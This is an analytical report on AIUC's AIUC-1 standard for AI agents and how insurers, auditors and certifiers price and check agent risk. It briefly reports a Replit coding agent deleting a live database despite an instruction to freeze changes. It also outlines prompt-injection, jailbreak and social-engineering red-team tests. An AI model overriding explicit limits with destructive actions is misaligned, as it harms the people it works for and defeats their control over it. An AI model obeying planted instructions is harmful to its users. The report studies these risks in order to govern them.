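# Insurer-written AI safety standards sold with audits and insurance

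## The parties, the products and the question

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little human supervision. For example, it might answer a customer's call, look up the order and issue a refund. Several start-ups now offer businesses insurance against agents' mistakes. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also writes its own safety standard, AIUC-1, tests products against it and certifies those that pass. This report uses "the bundle" to mean a standard, certification and insurance all designed or arranged by one firm. Its defenders regard it as a private form of safety regulation, because whoever pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Its critics doubt that a firm can judge customers strictly when it is also selling them several products.

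ElevenLabs sells voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. A business that buys one lets it speak to the public in the business's name. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from another seller of customer-service agents, lists risks that follow from this: misstated refund policies, unauthorised account changes, leaks of one customer's data to another and failures to hand a difficult case to a human. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a refund policy, and the airline lost the resulting case and had to honour the discount. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recount this in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report that AIUC led and that employees of insurers, universities and AI companies co-wrote.

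AIUC offered ElevenLabs a certificate and, with the backing of established insurers, a policy. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 categories of risk. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy existed by 24 February 2026 and covers financial loss from data leakage and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). In its announcement, ElevenLabs did not tell buyers how often the agents failed the tests or which insurers backed the policy.

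### What an insurer sells and how it sets the price

An insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of loss in return for a premium, which the policyholder pays in advance, usually for a year of cover. The policyholder bears each loss up to an agreed amount, the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Exclusions list the kinds of loss that the policy does not cover. A loss may be the policyholder's own, as when an AI agent deletes the company's database. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. A loss may also be a liability, as when an agent misleads a customer who then sues.

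An insurer can afford to make this promise because it spreads the risk across many customers. Suppose 1,000 sellers of agents each face a 1-in-100 chance per year of losing $200,000, and their losses are independent. Each seller alone will lose either nothing or $200,000, but an insurer covering all 1,000 can expect about ten losses, or $2 million, with a standard deviation of about three losses. A premium some hundreds of dollars above the average loss of $2,000 per seller will cover the claims in most years, and the insurer's capital covers the shortfall in the others.

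All of this depends on the agents failing independently. If the 1,000 agents run on the same model and one defect makes them all fail at once, the losses total $200 million. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. It is a serious worry for AI agents because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to a figure that Trout and colleagues cite.

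Underwriting is the work of deciding which risks to accept, on what terms and at what price. Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for the price of covering an AI agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. In an invented example, an agent handles a million conversations a year (exposure), makes a costly error in one of every 50,000 (probability) and costs its seller $2,000 per error (severity). The expected loss is 20 errors at $2,000 each, or $40,000. The next three terms multiply this figure, perhaps by 0.9 for good output filters, 1.2 for work in a sensitive sector such as finance, and 1.25 for the chance of a correlated failure, which brings it to $54,000. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $54,000 ÷ 0.9, or $60,000. A real premium must also pay for commissions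 and administration, which have no separate term in the formula.

The probability of a loss is the hard part to estimate. Underwriters can draw on decades of claims for house fires but have hardly any for AI agents. Trout and colleagues doubt that a claims record for agents would stay useful for long, because the length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, points to two further obstacles: agents leave a thin audit trail, and the same input can lead to different actions.

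Trout and colleagues therefore want to use tests in place of the missing claims data. Performance evaluations, which run the agent through realistic tasks, estimate how often it fails. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail, indicates how bad a failure can get. The same tests can support both a certificate and an insurance policy, which is the commercial reason for joining the two. In an interview with Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to car insurance: drivers pay less for cars with airbags, and agents that pass the audit could get better terms. But the tests can replace claims data only to the extent that the simulated conversations resemble real ones, and establishing that will take claims or close monitoring of live calls.

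### Who stands behind the policy

The "insurer" a customer deals with is often several firms. The carrier is the licensed insurance company that issues the policy and pays its claims. A managing general agent (MGA) designs, prices and sells policies on the carrier's behalf for a commission. Carriers delegate this work mostly in new or unusual lines of business, where they lack the technical knowledge. MGAs wrote about $89.9 billion of premiums in 2024, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best that Snape reports in *Why MGAs are poised to enter a 'strategic inflection point' in 2026*. The AI specialist Armilla, on its page *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, describes itself as an MGA and as a coverholder at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which means that it writes policies there on insurers' behalf. A reinsurer insures the carrier, taking on part of its losses, either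 across a whole class of policies or on a single large one, in return for part of the premium.

The firm that writes a safety standard and arranges the insurance may not be the one that pays when a certified product fails. Suppose a customer wins $1 million from the seller of an agent, and the seller's policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $5 million limit. The seller pays $25,000 and the carrier pays $975,000. If a reinsurer has agreed to bear half of the carrier's losses, it pays the carrier $487,500. The MGA that chose to insure the seller and set the price pays nothing. It may still lose income, because some contracts include a contingent commission, which is extra pay that rises when the MGA's policies produce fewer losses, and because the carrier can withdraw the MGA's authority to write policies.

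### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can create moral hazard, which means that policyholders take more risk because somebody else bears the consequences. For example, a seller might have staff approve every refund above $500 before its AI agent issues it. Once a policy covers wrongful refunds, the seller can dismiss the reviewers, save their wages and let the insurer pay for the extra errors. Deductibles help by leaving the policyholder with a share of each loss. Insurers also monitor their customers and refuse claims that arise from gross negligence. Trout (2026) defends insurance as private regulation in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He is a research fellow at AIUC, but did the underlying research before he joined. He concedes that moral hazard is a real danger, but argues that insurers can still reduce harm where policyholders had too little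 reason to take care in the first place.

Adverse selection concerns who buys insurance. Trout and colleagues compare two voice agents that handle financial advice and look much alike from outside, though only one has robust output filters and proper human oversight. Suppose the expected yearly losses are $20,000 for the careful seller and $100,000 for the careless one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both the average, $60,000. The careful seller declines because it would pay three times its expected losses. The insurer is left with the careless seller and a premium $40,000 below expected claims. Raising the price drives away any moderately careful customers it still has.

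There is some evidence that such differences between products are large. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar age and capability. The results varied widely, apparently because the companies had installed different safeguards. A test that detects such differences would let the insurer charge the careful seller $20,000 and the careless one $100,000, before margins, and both might buy. If every applicant eventually earns the certificate and pays the same price, the insurer still can't distinguish careful sellers from careless ones. A seller could also dismiss its reviewers after passing the test, so a certifier that wants to limit moral hazard has to test again while the policy runs.

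### Standards, audits, certificates and accreditation

People often use these words interchangeably, and sellers have little incentive to distinguish them. A standard is a document that sets requirements. It can prescribe results or design. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give the example of a water pipe. A performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible, because these leave makers free to innovate. They also point out that a standard for a coffee pot's cord alone cannot ensure that the pot is electrically safe, however strictly it is applied, because the danger may lie in the heating element.

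Testing produces evidence about a product, and an audit compares evidence such as test results, written policies and logs with the requirements of the standard. Certification adds a formal statement that the product passed, which neither testing nor an audit provides. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certifier or auditor is competent.

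A party's relation to the sale determines which of these things it may do. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the maker or supplier the first party, the buyer or user the second, and an independent body the third. The table below follows StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* for testing, certification and accreditation. The last column of the table gives the usual arrangement for an ISO management standard.

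| Activity | Result | Who can perform it | For an ISO management standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a standard | A set of requirements | Any organisation; formal standards need consensus and a recognised body's approval | ISO |
| Testing | Evidence of how a product behaves | Maker, buyer or independent laboratory | Varies with the standard |
| Audit | A report that sets evidence against requirements | Maker, buyer or outside auditor | Certification body |
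| Certification | Written assurance that the requirements are met | Independent third party only | Certification body |
| Accreditation | Recognition of a certifier's competence | Independent third party only | Accreditation body, usually national |

ISO does not certify anyone or let certifiers use its logo. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, though the buyer has one less check on that certifier. Accreditation is rare in the young AI assurance industry. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in the United Kingdom and add that few if any are accredited by the national body.

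AIUC combines roles that the ISO system keeps separate. It writes AIUC-1, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and accredits the outside auditors who collect the rest of the evidence, as the security executive Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC is a third party in that it neither makes nor buys the agent it certifies, but it is much less clear whether it is independent in the sense that matters to a buyer.

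### Coalitions, pledges and the positions in dispute

Besides buyers and sellers, the certificate might serve a coalition of AI developers, a group of companies that agree to keep certain safety practices and share some benefit in return, such as pooled safety research or joint insurance. Its most important members would be the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Trout observes that a disaster at one AI company would damage the whole industry, much as the accident at Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power. Each company therefore gains from its rivals' spending on safety and is tempted to free-ride by not matching it. A coalition open to every developer would also benefit those that spend nothing, so it needs an entry criterion, a condition that a developer must meet to join and to keep the benefits. The simplest criterion is a developer-written pledge,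 a safety commitment that the company drafts, interprets and can amend itself. Kvist told Goldman in July 2025 that AI companies were already retreating from such commitments. He has a rival product to sell, but any promise is weak in this way if its author can rewrite it. An outside certificate is the obvious alternative, provided that the certifier is harder to sway than the developer.

There are three main positions on who should do the checking. AIUC's is that one firm can do it all, from the standard to the policy. A second would give the work to licensed verifiers, private bodies known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government would authorise to check AI developers against safety outcomes. The remaining position is compulsory insurance: the law would oblige developers to carry cover for certain harms, and so put a carrier's capital behind the checking. They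 part on four points:

1. Does the history of insurers' safety work, Underwriters Laboratories above all, show that one firm can write, test, certify and insure, or only that insurers can pay for somebody else to test?
2. What does the certifier itself lose when it passes a product that later causes harm?
3. Do the standard and the policy reach the gravest harms from AI, or only the errors of customer-service agents and similar products?
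4. Could a certificate decide who joins a coalition of AI developers more credibly than the developers' own pledges?

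## How AIUC-1 turns a standard into an insurance policy

AIUC released the first version of AIUC-1 in 2025 and, according to Trout and colleagues, revises it every quarter. In its announcement for ElevenLabs, AIUC said it developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, Stanford University, the research non-profit MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for the security of online services. AIUC also consults a consortium of security chiefs at large companies. The consortium had more than 60 members on 3 February 2026, when the audit firm Schellman (2026) announced that it would audit against the standard, and more than 250 by the time the accounting firm KPMG announced a certificate of its own.

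Security chiefs approve the software their companies buy, and AIUC-1 covers their concerns about agents. It applies to a particular agent in commercial use and to the practices of the company behind it. It contains no controls for the providers of the underlying model or the cloud service the agent runs on.

### Requirements and evidence

AIUC sorts its requirements into six domains. The table condenses the account that the auditor gives in Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026).

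| Domain | What the auditor and the testers look for |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Policies on customer data, access controls, safeguards against leaks and against unauthorised training on the data |
| Security | Adversarial testing, access controls, monitoring, defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks |
| Safety | Third-party testing, monitoring, human review of harmful outputs |
| Reliability | Tests for hallucinations and unauthorised use of tools, with means of detecting both |
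| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes, plans for AI failures, checks on suppliers |
| Society | Guardrails against use of the agent for cyberattacks and against threats to national security |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to ignore its rules.

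Within each domain, AIUC numbers its requirements, marks each as mandatory or optional, and states which kinds of agent it applies to and how often the seller must meet it again. Requirement C006, reproduced in an unofficial copy in myctrl.tools' *Prevent output vulnerabilities*, is mandatory for every agent and must be met again every three months. It covers answers that could do technical damage, such as a reply containing a script that the customer's browser then runs. The seller must remove or neutralise such content before it reaches the user. Typical evidence is a screenshot of the code that does this.

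Other requirements call for documents or records. Under accountability, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the company must log what the agent does, tell users they are talking to an AI system and run a quality management system proportionate to its size. Under the society domain, the company must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, and it could apparently satisfy that wording with paperwork alone.

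### One requirement in full: hallucinations

Requirement D001, in the reliability domain, deals with hallucinations. It prescribes specific safeguards, including groundedness filters and citations visible to the user. Before the customer receives an answer, a groundedness filter compares the agent's draft with documents the seller trusts.

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks its agent about a coat she bought six weeks ago. The agent looks up the returns policy but drafts a reply offering a refund within 90 days. The filter compares the draft with the policy and estimates how likely it is that the policy supports the draft. If the estimate falls below a threshold chosen by the seller, the filter blocks the reply, and the agent tries again or hands the customer to a member of staff. *AI grounding verification*, a guide from Prediction Guard, a company that promotes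 such checks, contrasts this with prompt engineering. A model may not follow an instruction to answer only from the policy, but the filter runs separately and can stop the message.

The filter can make mistakes because it only estimates a probability. A low threshold lets some invented answers through, while a high one blocks correct answers and sends more customers to staff, which costs the seller money. The filter also cannot detect that the returns policy in its files is two years out of date.

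According to Prediction Guard, the first item of evidence under D001 is "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". This part of D001 is a design standard, because such code proves that the seller has a filter but shows very little about how well it works.

Requirement D002 adds a performance test. The spring 2026 copy in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* makes it mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. The seller must have outside experts test the agent for hallucinations at least every three months. Their report must state which risks they tested, how they tested them, what they found and when the seller will fix any problems. The seller must also keep records of the experts' qualifications and independence.

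This text sets no pass mark. If a seller's agent invented something in 4% of its answers and the seller set a date for the repair, the seller would seem to have the report that D002 requires. Yet Trout and colleagues state that certification depends on reaching certain benchmarks in standardised tests, and they present this as something the rival standards lack. Both can be true if AIUC sets the benchmarks in its own test procedure, but a buyer still cannot learn from the requirement what hallucination rate a certified agent may have.

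### From scope to certificate

Schellman estimated in April 2026 that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The company first chooses the certificate's scope, meaning which agent it will cover. Schellman advises companies with several agents to start with those that make the most decisions on their own, see the most sensitive data or would do the most harm if they failed. Because this is only advice, a company with ten agents could certify its safest one and put the certificate on its website. A buyer therefore needs to check that the certificate names the agent being sold.

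AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's policies, technical documents, safeguards and existing tests, and help the company fill them by updating policies or adding technical controls. AIUC therefore helps the company prepare before examining it, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Schellman, by contrast, presents itself as an assessor that gives no advice. The division of labour may vary, since Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor works with the client throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps.

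Once the company has closed the gaps, AIUC attacks the agent. Its testers use scenarios modelled on documented failures to try to make the agent hallucinate, leak data, call a tool it should not use or obey a planted instruction. A tester might pose as a customer and claim that a manager has already approved a refund. According to AIUC's announcement for ElevenLabs, the exercise normally involves more than 5,000 simulations, but the trade publication CFO Dive reports just over 900 technical tests for KPMG's product, aIQ Capture. KPMG says those tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities.

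The number of tests limits what an insurer can learn from them. An agent with a failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests in a row, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Passing all of 5,835 tests, the number ElevenLabs reported, would therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,900 with 95% confidence, while passing all of 900 would rule out only rates above 1 in 300. The hypothetical agent with the $60,000 premium made one costly error in every 50,000 conversations, and confirming a rate that low would take about 150,000 tests without a failure.

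Testers pick hard cases, so an agent should fail more often in tests than on ordinary calls, but nobody knows how much more often. An underwriter can use the results to rank two agents given the same tests, but not yet to predict the insurance claims they will lead to.

After the tests, the auditor examines the evidence for each requirement, which according to Sensiba (2026) includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Under the February 2026 partnership, Schellman collects this evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. However, when Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May, it described the certification as "conducted by Schellman". A reader would conclude that an independent auditor had decided to certify the company. Fieldguide also has a business interest in the standard,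 since auditors can use its platform to carry out AIUC-1 audits.

AIUC repeats the adversarial tests every quarter, but the audit of documents and code is annual. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results. This is good advice because a seller may replace the model behind its agent several times a year. Neither Schellman nor Fieldguide explains what happens to a certificate if the agent fails a retest.

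The public accounts of the process also leave out fees. Auditors advertise to the sellers of agents, so presumably the seller chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Schellman does not say whether the seller pays AIUC separately for the gap review, the first tests and the retests, or buys them as a package.

### The auditors and the accountants' institute

AIUC decides who may audit against its standard. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026. It then had to pass a "witness audit", in which AIUC reviewed its work on a real client, Cresta, which sells an AI platform for customer service. By 4 November 2026 Sensiba had full accreditation and described itself as one of only a few firms that did. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, had announced provisional accreditation that May. The British standards body BSI now sells these audits too, according to its *AIUC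 Agentic AI Certification*.

Schellman's authority to audit against AIUC-1 comes from AIUC. Schellman also has approval from ANAB, an American accreditation body, to certify companies against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The two accreditations are easy to confuse. An unofficial wiki, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, calls Schellman an "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor". A buyer who made the same mistake would believe that an outside body had checked Schellman's competence to audit against AIUC-1.

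In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a much more established organisation. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the partnership on 19 October. Their joint product combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Under SOC 2, the AICPA's own framework, an accountant examines a technology supplier's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality and gives an opinion on them. Corporate buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. With the combined product, a supplier could have its company-wide controls and its agent's behaviour examined together.

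AIUC seems to have kept its central role. According to Sensiba's announcement, published about two weeks after the news of the partnership, AIUC still runs the technical tests and accredits the auditors. Sensiba says that a certificate follows the tests and the audit but doesn't say who issues it. An accountant who signs an opinion can be sued over it and can lose a professional licence, so an accountant's signature would give anyone relying on the certificate a second party with something to lose. If AIUC alone issues the certificate and the accountants only supply evidence, the partnership brings AIUC more customers and a respected name, but AIUC still decides who is certified.

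### From certificate to policy

AIUC announced the ElevenLabs policy on 11 February 2026 and described it as the first to go live based on AIUC-1. It gave one example of an insurable event, an agent giving a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest's account adds data leakage. In the announcement, AIUC identified the carriers only as "leading insurers" and gave no limit, deductible, premium or list of exclusions.

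Without those terms, outsiders cannot judge how much protection the policy gives. ElevenLabs' platform powers more than three million voice agents, so a limit of $5 million a year for all of them together would come to about $1.67 per agent. That limit could still be ample for scattered errors, but it would be close to useless if one faulty update made thousands of agents misquote prices at once.

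It is also unclear whom the policy pays. ElevenLabs obtained it, and AIUC wrote that insurers can now cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, but this wording doesn't establish whether those customers are insured themselves. If a bank's ElevenLabs agent quotes a borrower the wrong fee, the borrower will complain to the bank, as Air Canada's passenger did to the airline. If the bank is insured, it can claim under the policy directly. If only ElevenLabs is insured, the bank must first establish that ElevenLabs owes it compensation, and many software contracts limit what a supplier owes.

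The certificate can affect a policy when the insurer decides whether to offer cover, when it sets the price and when it handles a claim. In AIUC's announcement, Kvist said that insurers offer this cover to companies that earn the certificate, which makes it a condition of cover. On price, Kvist has spoken of better terms for agents that pass, but AIUC has not published a schedule that links test scores to premiums, so it is unclear whether a seller that barely passes pays more than one that passes easily. If both pay the same, some of the adverse selection that the tests were meant to prevent returns.

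A standard can also affect whether a claim is paid, which gets less publicity but could matter most to a policyholder. Trout and colleagues observe that a company's lapse from a standard can give its insurer grounds to refuse a claim. They cite cyber insurance, where disputes over cover arise when a policyholder has misrepresented its certificate under the security standard ISO 27001 or let it lapse. Suppose a seller passes its audit in January. In May it switches off its agent's groundedness filter because the filter blocks too many correct answers, and in June the agent promises a shop's customers refunds that the shop never offered. The insurer could argue that it had agreed to cover an agent with a working filter. This gives the seller a strong reason to leave the filter on, but if it doesn't, its insurance may pay nothing towards the refunds the shop has to honour.

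Logs also connect the standard to the policy. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers limit accumulation risk by excluding losses that originate in a failure of the underlying model. To apply the exclusion, a claims handler has to work out whether the model failed or the seller connected it badly. The handler cannot do this without a record of what the agent received and did, which AIUC-1's accountability domain requires the company to keep. These logs may therefore help sellers prove some claims and insurers reject others.

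Businesses that use AI agents may already have some cover without knowing it. Trout and colleagues use the term "silent coverage" for older policies, such as cyber or professional liability insurance, whose wording is general enough to include AI risks without mentioning AI. They cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to those policies. A policy that names hallucinations as a covered cause of loss is most valuable to a company whose older insurance now excludes them.

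### AIUC's legal role, money and customers

AIUC describes its business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. It is unclear from this description whether AIUC is a carrier, a managing general agent (MGA) or a broker. It attributed the ElevenLabs cover to other insurers, so it is probably not the carrier of that policy. Whether it is an MGA or a broker affects what it would lose by certifying a bad agent. An MGA may forfeit its contingent commission and its authority to write policies if claims run high. A broker finds cover for a client and takes a commission on the sale, so high claims would mainly damage its reputation and future business.

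Neely (2026) reported in *AIUC $40m*, published on 22 September 2026, that AIUC had raised $40 million. He cited an interview with Kvist on the technology site Latent.Space and did not name the investors. He also repeated AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. AIUC's entire funding would cover a fifth of one such loss, and its investors presumably expect it to spend the money on staff and growth. A policyholder with a large claim therefore depends on the unnamed carrier to pay it.

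Announcements and press reports from 2026 name at least five companies with certified products, but give no total: ElevenLabs, Fieldguide, KPMG, and the coding companies Lovable and Cursor. These products carry different risks from the voice agents that were the standard's first insured use. A voice agent that misquotes a refund policy costs its owner a few hundred dollars at a time, whereas a coding agent can delete a database in one step, and KPMG's agent works inside an accounting firm. Of the five, only ElevenLabs has publicly announced an insurance policy based on its certificate. Fieldguide presented its certificate as reassurance for customers and for the legal and purchasing departments that vet its product. On this evidence, AIUC can sell the certificate without the insurance, in which case no insurer has risked money on the judgement that the buyer's agent is safe.

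### How AIUC-1 compares with other standards

The fullest published comparison, by Trout and colleagues, sets AIUC-1 beside ISO 42001, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US agency NIST, and STAR for AI, a programme of the Cloud Security Alliance. They disclose that three of them work for AIUC, but the title page gives that affiliation to four, including two of the company's founders. To limit the bias, they applied the same criteria to all four standards and used only the published texts, and the co-authors from outside AIUC take no position on which is best. The table is based on their comparison.

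| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI RMF | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | International standards body | US government agency | Industry body | Private company |
| First release | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Revision | Probably every five years | Every few years | Not known | Every quarter |
| Certificate | Yes | No, voluntary guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability tests | Required, no pass mark | Recommended, no pass mark | Required, no pass mark | Required, with benchmarks to meet |
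| Subject | An organisation's management of any machine-learning system | Risks of any machine-learning system | Mainly cybersecurity of systems built on language models | Security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses use |
| Hallucinations | No mention; a general duty to define checks | Named as a risk, with suggested safeguards | Covered by a general control on invalid outputs | Specific safeguards and outside tests |

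The row on hallucinations shows what a buyer gets from each standard. A company with an ISO 42001 certificate has defined and documented a method of its own choosing for checking its AI systems. A company certified under AIUC-1 has put particular safeguards in place and let outsiders test the result. AIUC-1 certification is more informative to someone about to buy a customer-service agent, but it goes out of date faster and requires more work from the seller. Trout and colleagues concede that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target".

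Because AIUC-1 is revised quarterly, two agents certified nine months apart may have met different requirements, and buyers can't compare their certificates directly without knowing which version applied to each. ISO's slower cycle avoids that problem, but agents change so quickly that a standard written five years ago would barely mention them.

Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to NIST's AI framework, not ISO 42001, when they decide whether a company took reasonable care with AI. In cybersecurity, courts have preferred NIST's framework to ISO 27001, apparently because it is free, public and written by a government agency. AIUC has mapped its own requirements to NIST's AI framework. But under American common law, a certificate will almost never settle a negligence case by itself, because the court weighs the costs and benefits of further precautions in each case. The test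 reports and records behind the certificate may help the defence more than the certificate itself.

Companies can use more than one of the four. Schellman, which sells audits for both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, recommends ISO 42001 first for organisations with mature governance and AIUC-1 first for those whose strength is technical safeguards. Fieldguide already held an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report when it obtained AIUC-1. The Cloud Security Alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, though it might look like AIUC's closest competitor. In June 2026 it added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR Registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

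### Firms that do part of the work

Most organisations in this market do only one or two of the jobs that AIUC combines. ISO and NIST only write the documents. The Cloud Security Alliance writes requirements and runs a registry. Schellman, Coalfire, Sensiba and BSI audit against standards, and BSI also publishes standards in other fields. Armilla approaches the market from the insurance side. It is an MGA and Lloyd's coverholder, so its legal role is on record, unlike AIUC's.

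A seller of agents could assemble something similar from separate firms. It could get an ISO 42001 certificate and adversarial tests from Schellman, then apply to Armilla for a policy. No single firm would then profit from every stage. But Armilla's underwriters would have to work out how to price the policy from a certificate about management practices and tests that someone else designed for another purpose. AIUC, by contrast, designs its tests with the insurer's questions in mind.

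## The case for letting insurers write the standard

In July 2025 AIUC's founders published *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an essay arguing that standards, audits and insurance belong together. They argue that whoever pays for an AI system's failures wants accurate tests of it, and they prefer this arrangement to both legislation and developers' voluntary commitments. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist trace the idea to Benjamin Franklin, who they say solved Philadelphia's fire crisis with insurance that rewarded safer building and punished recklessness. Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded AIUC, so they are also describing their own product.

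### The founders' argument

The argument has four premises:

1. When an AI agent fails, somebody loses money, and the company that built or sold the agent often has to make good the loss.
2. An insurer that takes over this loss earns more if it knows how likely the loss is. It therefore wants accurate tests, whereas a seller left to itself would prefer easy ones.
3. The insurer can make its customers act on the results. The standard tells them which precautions to take, the audit shows whether they took them, and a higher premium or a refusal of cover penalises those that did not.
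4. Claims reveal which precautions failed, so the insurer can correct the standard and the tests and set next year's prices more accurately.

The founders conclude that an insurer's standard will follow the real risks more closely than a law would and bind companies more tightly than their own promises would.

Suppose callers discover that voice agents will give a discount to anyone who reads out an invented promotional code. An insurer that receives forty such claims in a quarter can add the trick to its adversarial tests and charge more to sellers whose agents fall for it. Those sellers fix their agents, claims fall, and cheaper cover attracts more sellers, from whose claims the insurer learns about the next trick. This process needs the standard, the audits and the insurance together. Without a standard, the insurer would have to negotiate precautions with one customer at a time. Without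 audits, it could not tell who had taken them. Without insurance, nobody would have a financial reason to keep the standard up to date.

Something similar has happened in medicine. The Closed Claims Project pooled data on malpractice claims and turned them into best practices. According to Trout and colleagues, these practices helped cause a sharp fall in deaths while insurance became easier to get.

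The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, argue that government regulators have no informational advantage on average and are not paid for performance. An official who approves a useless hallucination test keeps the same salary, while an insurer that relies on one pays the claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) adds that nobody knows early in a technology's life which harms it will cause, and by the time they are obvious, the technology is hard to change. Insurers can tighten or relax their requirements as they learn. AIUC, for example, revises its standard every quarter, more often than a legislature could realistically revise a law.

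A weakness of voluntary commitments is that the developer can rewrite them. A developer that breaches the terms of its insurance policy can lose its cover and have to pay for the next failure itself.

Both comparisons assume that the firm pays claims. AIUC probably doesn't pay claims on the one policy it has announced, so the argument applies most directly to the carrier.

### Why the argument needs liability law

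In their 2026 report, Trout and colleagues claim more broadly that insurers balance the interests of their clients, the clients' customers and the public, provided that liability law is effective.

The seller of a voice agent is the insurer's client, and it wants a low premium and a quick audit. The shop that uses the agent, and the people who call the shop, want the agent to make no mistakes. Others who could be harmed, such as a company whose servers a hijacked agent attacks, have no contract with anyone involved. Only the client pays the insurer, but the insurer has a financial reason to protect everyone else because it must pay when they win compensation from its client. That reason is weaker when they are less likely to win.

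Suppose a $1 million precaution would prevent a 1-in-10 chance of $50 million in harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $5 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But if victims could trace the harm to the developer and win in court only one time in ten, the insurer's expected payout would be $500,000. The insurer would lose money by paying for the precaution and have little reason to demand it.

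In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI objected to the draft's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others. The institute wrote that "insurance likely will not work without liability". Trout agrees that liability determines how far insurance can regulate companies. He cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to people who win compensation for injuries, so liability and insurance already work as one system.

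Recent lawmaking has mostly moved away from AI liability. The European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. In California, the governor vetoed a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm, and a year later signed S.B. 53, which is based on disclosure. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the new law limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Ordinary law still applies, and it made Air Canada honour its chatbot's discount, but it is much less certain to make a developer pay for a catastrophe that involved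 several companies and a criminal.

Liability deals with harm to outsiders, but even good liability law doesn't solve public-good problems, according to another post published by the Institute for Law & AI. Safety research poses such a problem because a developer that pays for a discovery cannot stop its rivals from using it.

### When insurance reduces harm on balance

Trout asks a harder question than the founders do, which is when buying insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. He compares an insured company with the same company uninsured, which would still face courts, customers and its own interest in survival. Insurance makes the company less careful, but the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions make it more careful. When the gain in care is larger than the loss, Trout calls the difference a net regulatory effect.

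Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on safety, because up to that point each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. Competition has pushed its spending down to $60 million. It then buys insurance, becomes less careful and cuts spending to $50 million. If the insurer's conditions force spending up to $80 million, insurance has raised it by $20 million overall. If they raise it only to $55 million, the public would have been safer without the insurance. If the developer had already been spending the right amount, the insurer could not have improved on it.

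Trout therefore begins with the reasons companies take too little care. The table lists the main ones and how far he thinks each applies to frontier developers.

| Reason for too little care | What an insurer could do about it | Importance for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it ignores larger damages | Charge in advance for damages the company could never pay | Real for smaller start-ups, minor for the giants |
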